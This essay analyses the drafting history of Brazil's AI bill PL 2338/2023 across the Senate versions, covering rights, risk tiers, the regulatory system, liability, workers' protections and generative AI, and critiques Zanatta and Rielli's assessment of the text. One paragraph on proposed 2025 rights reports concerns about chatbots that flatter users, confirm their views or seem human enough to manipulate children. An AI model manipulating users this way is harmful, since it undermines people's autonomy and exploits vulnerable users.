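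The change helps people affected by high-risk systems in one way, because they no longer have to show that the effect on them was serious. But people harmed by other systems lose rights. Credit scoring is probably one of those systems, since the 2023 high-risk list named it and the Senate's list does not. A person refused a loan by software therefore has the rights in Article 6 only if credit counts as an essential private service. Under the 2023 text she could have contested the refusal regardless, provided it significantly affected her interests.

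### Whether risk tiers and rights support each other

Zanatta treats risk regulation and rights as parts of one design, though he does not argue in detail that each strengthens the other. He and Bioni welcomed the 2023 text on that basis. In December 2024, Zanatta and Rielli quoted a study by their colleagues, according to which the level of risk should set the "intensity of obligations, rights, and duties". By then, the bill had changed. The 2023 text varied only companies' duties by risk tier, whereas the Senate text also varies people's rights. Zanatta and Rielli note that the chapter on rights did not change in the final stage, but they do not discuss the earlier narrowing of those rights.

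There is a good case for combining the two. An employer that has assessed how its software affects fundamental rights can explain a rejection more easily than one that has not. In turn, regulators can use applicants' complaints to identify which systems need stricter rules. But regulators most need complaints about systems outside the high-risk tier, which they have not yet examined, and the Senate text gives people little information on which to base a complaint about those systems.

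The main objection is that people's rights now depend on how a company classifies its own system. Calling a hiring tool low-risk does not legally make it so, but the employer is usually the first to apply the list. If it considers the tool low-risk, it will not tell applicants how to request an explanation. A rejected applicant then has to dispute the classification, without knowing how the tool works, before she can use her rights.

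The May 2023 text required a preliminary assessment of every system, and a record of that assessment when the system was not classed as high-risk. It also mentioned possible penalties for fraudulent or incomplete assessments. The Senate text makes the assessment optional, even though much more now depends on the result.

The best reply is that everyone keeps the same minimum rights and that regulators can reclassify a system or extend the high-risk list. Grading rights by risk also makes sense because a duty to explain every song recommendation would cost a lot and help few people. The Coalition accepts grading as proportionate. But Brazilians already have many of the minimum rights under the LGPD. Regulators must also consult before adding a use to the high-risk list, so the change would probably come too late for a job applicant who has already been rejected.

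The Coalition proposes to extend Article 6 to systems in any risk tier when someone shows danger or actual harm. This would work for visible harm, such as an injury, but a rejected job applicant may need the explanation to find out whether she has suffered discrimination. The 2023 test of significant effects suits her better because she knows she didn't get the job, even if she doesn't know why. Congress could restore that test for contestation and human review and keep the high-risk list for companies' duties. Companies would lose some certainty, since "significant" is open to dispute. Still, the idea that risk tiers and rights support each other fits the May 2023 text better than the version Zanatta urged senators to pass.

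### New rights proposed in 2025

The Chamber can still change the list of rights. In June 2026 its president, Hugo Motta, said that deputies were still working on their text and that progress depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). Data Privacy Brasil asked deputies in September 2025 to add three rights, in proposals that Zanatta did not sign.

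Data Privacy Brasil wants people to be able to oppose the use of their personal data to build datasets and train AI, whatever the risk tier. It complains that companies such as X, LinkedIn and Meta decided to train AI on users' data by default. The companies changed their terms of use and justified the training by "legitimate interest", a ground in the LGPD that does not require consent. The organisation finds that the LGPD's existing right to object has had little effect and that the ANPD has not done enough. If weak enforcement is the problem, a second right may fail for the same reason. But the new right would be broader, because the LGPD allows people to object only when the processing breaches the law.

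The organisation also proposes a right not to be abusively manipulated by AI in ways that harm personal autonomy. It is mainly concerned about chatbots that flatter users and confirm their opinions, or that seem so human that users, especially children, feel they have a relationship with a person. It adds that heavy use may push some people, particularly those with certain mental health conditions, towards paranoia or a distorted sense of reality. It expects that this right would make developers limit how human their systems seem.

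This right would apply at every tier, so it would cover the character chatbots that the high-risk list leaves out. Gomes had rejected an amendment on safety measures for interactive AI in November 2024, saying the subject needed public hearings and possibly a separate law. The organisation's wording does not define "abusive", so courts would have to distinguish manipulation from ordinary persuasion, which is difficult.

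The last proposal applies only to high-risk systems. It would let affected people take part in preliminary assessments and algorithmic impact assessments, directly or through civil organisations that represent collective interests. Companies would have to consider their objections and invite vulnerable groups whose rights the system could harm. Data Privacy Brasil argues that assessments should not consider economic and technological interests alone, and that collective representation keeps individual voices from being scattered. Gomes's November report had left public participation in impact assessments until afterwards, and the committee had also removed workers' right to take part.

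The proposal's drafting is circular because people would have the right to take part in the preliminary assessment only if the system is high-risk, which is what the assessment is supposed to establish. Moving the right to Article 5 would solve this, but companies would then have to consult people about low-risk systems too.

Zanatta's work supports the collective part of the proposal only indirectly. The collective rights in his book on data protection are claims brought in court, while the proposal concerns companies' assessments before a system goes on the market. His early worry that a few specialised NGOs might bargain in place of ordinary citizens is also a reason for caution. The duty to invite vulnerable groups would reduce that danger if companies looked beyond the organisations they already know.

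## What changed between the drafts, and what Zanatta made of it

Zanatta and Rielli's analysis compares only the version of PL 2338/2023 that Eduardo Gomes, the rapporteur, presented on 28 November 2024 with the one the CTIA approved a week later. Several of the largest changes came earlier. According to the Senado Federal, Gomes published a preliminary text in April 2024 and a formal report in June, which he supplemented on 4 July, 28 November and 3 December. When Zanatta and Rielli list what the committee "maintained", they mean what it kept from the 28 November version, which was not necessarily in Senator Pacheco's bill of May 2023.

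### One authority becomes a system

Pacheco's bill, available in English in AGORA's *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023), required the government to designate a single competent authority to issue rules, inspect companies and impose penalties. The authority would have to coordinate with sector regulators, but it would be "the central body for the application of this Law".

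Gomes's June text, printed in the Senado Federal's *Pauta da 16ª Reunião* (2024), replaced this arrangement with the SIA. A coordinating authority issues general rules, and the regulators of health, telecoms, aviation and other sectors apply the law and can impose penalties in their own fields. None of them is subordinate to the coordinator, and a federal mediation chamber settles their disputes. The coordinator has full powers only over activities that have no regulator. The June text left the government to choose the coordinator, but the Senate's final text names the ANPD. It also adds a committee of scientists and experts to the system, alongside the CRIA, a council for cooperation between regulators.

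Zanatta and Rielli write that businesses in many industries wanted the sectoral approach because they feared a powerful new state agency. But the idea did not come only from business. At a hearing on enforcement on 13 May 2022, recorded in the Senado Federal's *Ata da 5ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), the academic Fernando Filgueiras argued for relying on existing regulators, since software that helps companies fix prices raises different problems from software that handles health data. Andriei Gutierrez, who spoke for a digital business association, agreed but warned that one regulator might be too strict and another too lenient, and suggested a government committee to harmonise them.

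Zanatta, speaking on the same panel, also favoured "polycentric" regulation, in which several connected bodies act together, but he wanted the network to include research centres and public-interest groups as well as state regulators. He thought the choice of authority mattered less than support for science and for those groups. He proposed using Brazil's fund for collective rights, having the justice system and specialised NGOs investigate jointly, and having civil society carry out audits. He also warned against carelessly borrowing "responsive regulation", in which a regulator starts with persuasion and moves to penalties if that fails. In a country like Brazil, he said, civil society often lacks money and companies can influence officials through lobbying and events.

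The SIA meets only part of this programme. It spreads power among several regulators. Zanatta and Rielli note that the CRIA can make cooperation agreements with civil society, but they do not return to the question of who would pay for NGOs to take part. They also contrast the SIA with a centralised European model built around the EU's AI Office. This overstates the difference, because the EU leaves much of the enforcement of its AI law to national authorities.

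### More bans and a shorter high-risk list

The June text was stricter than Pacheco's 2023 bill in some respects. It added bans on autonomous weapons, on systems that enable the production of child sexual abuse material, and on predicting crime from people's traits or past behaviour. Pacheco's bill had allowed crime prediction as a high-risk use.

Pacheco's bill let the police use live facial recognition only if Congress first passed a specific law and a judge gave permission. The June text banned it for private operators as well, but gave the police four exceptions that need no further law.

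The June text also banned any system that enables the production of child abuse material, whatever its purpose. The phrase "for the purpose of" was added to the article later, and Coalizão Direitos na Rede now wants to delete it. Zanatta and Rielli do not comment on the phrase.

The high-risk list shrank from fourteen uses in 2023 to thirteen in June and twelve in December. Senator Carlos Viana, who chaired the CTIA, had proposed removing credit scoring from the list and limiting the entry on biometric identification. Gomes partly accepted the proposal on biometric identification, reasoning that its mass use had shown that it does not generally cause significant harm. This reasoning is weak because a widely used technology can still harm a minority of the people it identifies.

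Gomes refused to reclassify systems that assess people's capacity for debt, writing that they "undeniably" have relevant consequences and should remain high-risk. Yet the list in the same document has no entry for them, and neither does the Senate's final list. He may have thought that the entry on essential private services covered credit, or the omission may be a drafting error. A borrower could cite his explanation to argue that credit scoring is high-risk, but a bank could reply that the Senate voted on the list, not on the rapporteur's comments on an earlier draft. Zanatta and Rielli reproduce the final list without mentioning credit.

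Viana also wanted to stop the authority from updating the lists of high-risk and prohibited uses. Gomes rejected this because new applications appear faster than Congress can legislate. His own text still narrowed the authority's power. Pacheco's bill let it identify new prohibited uses, but from June it could add only to the high-risk list. This limit is easier to defend than Viana's proposal, because a ban is a serious step and there are good reasons to leave it to elected legislators.

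### Civil liability

Under Pacheco's bill, companies would be strictly liable for damage caused by high-risk or prohibited systems, so victims would not have to prove fault. For other systems, the bill presumed that the company was at fault unless it proved otherwise. Zanatta and Bioni praised these rules in May 2023.

Gomes removed them in June 2024. His text refers consumer cases to the Consumer Protection Code and most others to the Civil Code, which imposes strict liability when an activity is inherently risky. A judge deciding whether that rule applies must consider whether the system is high-risk under the AI law. The judge can also shift the burden of proof to the company if the victim cannot produce the evidence, or if the way the system works makes proof too onerous.

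Under the 2023 text, the rejected job applicant from the previous section would have had to show that the hiring software caused her damage, but not that anyone was careless. Under the June text, she would first have to persuade a judge that using the software is a risky activity in the Civil Code's sense. The high-risk label would help her, but the outcome is less certain.

Gomes argued that the existing codes had proved adequate for technology that is already part of daily life. Some legal scholars had taken a similar view in 2022. Anderson Schreiber, a law professor, told the Commission of Jurists that a single regime for all AI would be a mistake, because the same technique can serve very different activities. He also thought existing law would usually lead to strict liability. So the change was more than a concession to companies, although it leaves victims with more to argue in court.

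In December, Zanatta and Rielli wrote only that the rules on civil liability "were also maintained". This fits their comparison of the last two versions, but a reader could easily conclude that the bill still contained the rules Zanatta had welcomed.

### The preliminary assessment becomes optional

The June text kept the duty in Pacheco's bill to assess every system's risk before release and extended it to the applicator as well as the developer. It also required companies to keep records of all their assessments for five years.

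By 5 December, the bill said that companies "may" carry out a preliminary assessment, rather than that they "must". Senator Mecias de Jesus had proposed an amendment to make the assessment voluntary. The final wording matches his proposal, though this does not prove that his amendment was the reason for the change. In the June text, a company had to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment if the preliminary assessment classed its system as high-risk. The final text had to drop that link, because otherwise a company could have avoided both assessments by skipping the first.

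The four-stage method for impact assessments that the 2023 and June texts required also disappeared. Data Privacy Brasil's September 2025 proposals on both points would therefore largely restore what earlier drafts contained. Zanatta and Rielli wrote that the bill's core structure "was preserved". That is true of the tiers, but they work less well if companies don't have to check which one they are in.

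### Workers' protection in November

Pacheco's bill treated hiring and worker management as high-risk but had no section on work. The June text added one, but it only provided for guidelines, which the CRIA would write with the Ministry of Labour to reduce harm such as job losses, improve health and safety, and promote collective bargaining.

Stronger rules on mass layoffs and on workers' participation in algorithmic impact assessments must have entered the bill after that, because Gomes removed them on 28 November. Zanatta and Rielli write that he did so at the request of the CNI, the national confederation of industry. Fenadados, a federation of data-processing workers, and the CUT union confederation opposed the CNI on this. Zanatta had co-written a text on AI and workers' rights earlier that year.

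Layoffs can arguably be left to labour law, since it makes little difference to dismissed workers whether AI or ordinary software replaced them. That argument does not apply to workers' participation in impact assessments. An employer that wants to know how monitoring software affects its staff has good reason to ask them, and participation would not have given them a veto.

Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024), issued on 3 December, described the changes as setbacks for workers' fundamental rights. It cited article 7 of the Constitution, which promises workers protection from automation but leaves the details to ordinary law, and guidelines alone do little to provide that protection. The organisation still supported the November text because the text sought to balance innovation and rights and kept the risk-based approach.

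Senator Marcos Rogério then tried to delete the remaining protections for workers, saying they would create excessive bureaucracy. Gomes refused. The approved text kept the guidelines and added a fourth aim, continuous training for workers.

### Online content and generative AI in December

The committee had received 149 amendments by its meeting on 28 November, according to the Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024). By its December meeting there were 198. Zanatta and Rielli write that the disputes that week were mainly about copyright and information integrity. The bill defines information integrity in terms of an environment that provides reliable, diverse and accurate information.

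Until then, the bill would have let regulators class a new use of AI as high-risk because it endangered information integrity, freedom of expression, the democratic process or political pluralism. Gomes removed this ground from Article 15, citing the need to guarantee freedom of expression. He also added Article 77, under which only specific legislation can regulate aspects of online content that may affect freedom of expression. The article expressly includes the use of AI to moderate and recommend content.

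Zanatta and Rielli do not say who asked for these changes. Brasil de Fato attributed an earlier failure to vote on the bill to lobbying by technology companies and the CNI, and to resistance from the right and far right. That shows who opposed the bill at the time, but not who obtained Article 77.

The June text went even further, listing as high-risk the large-scale automated production and recommendation of content by online services that aim to maximise the time people spend on them. A social network's recommendation system would therefore have needed an impact assessment. The approved text does not list such systems, and Article 77 makes it doubtful that a regulator could add them.

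The case for Article 77 is strongest where a rule would require officials to judge whether information is reliable. A government could abuse such a power, and Congress is better placed to set its limits. But a rule could also require a platform to test whether its recommendations lead teenagers towards videos about self-harm, without letting the state decide which political statements are true. Article 77 seems to treat both kinds of rule the same way. Zanatta and Rielli discuss the changes under the heading "possible setbacks" but give no argument against them.

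The committee also deleted a requirement that developers of generative AI identify, analyse and mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks before selling a system. These included risks to fundamental rights, the environment and information integrity. The equivalent requirement for general-purpose models in the June draft was stricter. Developers would have had to show through testing, with help from independent experts, that they had reduced such risks, and to document those they could not remove.

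Zanatta and Rielli call the deletion a "substantial change". Their own example of the character chatbot shows why it matters, because the deleted duty would have applied before a child used the chatbot and without proof of bad intent. The approved text still addresses systemic risk and requires an identifier in synthetic content, but identifying a harmful conversation as synthetic does not make it safer.

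Copyright protections, by contrast, became stronger. The June text left payment for the use of protected works to a supervised experiment, while the approved text requires companies to pay rights holders, who can also object to some uses. Marcos Rogério tried to remove the subject from the bill and failed. Zanatta and Rielli count the copyright section as one of civil society's main victories.

### Why Zanatta still urged approval

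The CTIA approved the bill on 5 December by symbolic vote, as Congresso em Foco's *Comissão sobre inteligência artificial aprova regulamentação* (2024) reported. In such a vote, the chair does not record how each member voted. Zanatta and Rielli call the approval unanimous and say they view the consensus "very positively". They judge that the text "remains protective of fundamental rights", and they asked the Senate, and then the Chamber, to pass it without setbacks.

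They had several reasons. In 2021 and 2022, much of the private sector had wanted a law made only of principles, like Bill 21/2020. The Senate text is a large advance on that. Compared with Pacheco's bill, it has more bans and stronger copyright protection, but weaker individual rights and less certain liability.

Timing also explains their tone, because when they published, further amendments could still have removed the copyright section or the regulators' powers. The compromise had unusually broad support. Gomes named as supporters Febraban, the banks' federation; FIESP, São Paulo's industry federation; and Coalizão Direitos na Rede. Reopening one part of the deal to help workers might have led business groups to reopen others.

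Zanatta and Rielli add that more than 35,000 people had backed the bill on a congressional website. Those people chose to take part, so the figure is evidence that the bill had active supporters, but it is a poor measure of public opinion in general.

These are good reasons for preferring the bill to no law. They are weaker support for the claim that it remained protective, because that claim needed a comparison with the 2023 text. In their article, Zanatta and Rielli acknowledged the losses of the final weeks, including the workers' rules and the generative AI duty, but not the earlier losses.

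The Coalizão was more guarded in its support and later asked deputies to restore much of what the Senate had weakened.

Critics on the other side found even the softened bill too burdensome. Senator Marcos Pontes, vice-chair of the CTIA, had proposed an alternative of 22 articles, from which Gomes took only the principles. The Brazilian lawyers' institute IAB, commenting on the July version, accepted that Brazil needed an AI law but wanted more debate first. An article in Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) warned that a law meant to give companies predictability could reduce it if the Chamber left the text unchanged. This criticism has some basis, because words such as "significant" and "abusive" leave much for regulators and courts to decide. But many of those qualifiers narrow companies' duties, so deleting them would make the law stricter as well as clearer.

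### The bill in the Chamber

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, according to the Senado Federal. The Chamber set up a special committee chaired by Luísa Canziani, with Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. Canziani had written the substitute for Bill 21/2020 that Zanatta opposed, but Ribeiro drafts the text in this committee.

The committee held public hearings in 2025. Carneiro and Fernandes (2025) summarised the 16 September hearing for the Chamber in *Informação Técnica*. Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça (2025) followed the hearings for Data Privacy Brasil in *Audiências públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados*. Neither their report nor the organisation's September 2025 proposals name Zanatta as an author.

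In December 2025, the government sent Congress a separate bill to create the SIA. Under the Constitution, only the president may propose laws that create federal administrative bodies, and PL 2338/2023 came from a senator. A bill from the government therefore makes the SIA harder to challenge in court. But Congress could now pass the rules on AI before it creates the system meant to enforce them, or change one bill without adapting the other.

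Deputies did not vote on the dates planned in May 2026. On 26 May, Jornal Empresas & Negócios still expected the two bills to come up together. Hugo Motta postponed the vote in June, and it was later put off until after the October elections. On 1 October 2026, PL 2338/2023 was still before the Chamber.

The bill should survive the end of the legislature in early 2027. The Chamber archives most unfinished proposals at that point, but its rules exempt those that came from the Senate. A newly elected Chamber could still rewrite the text.
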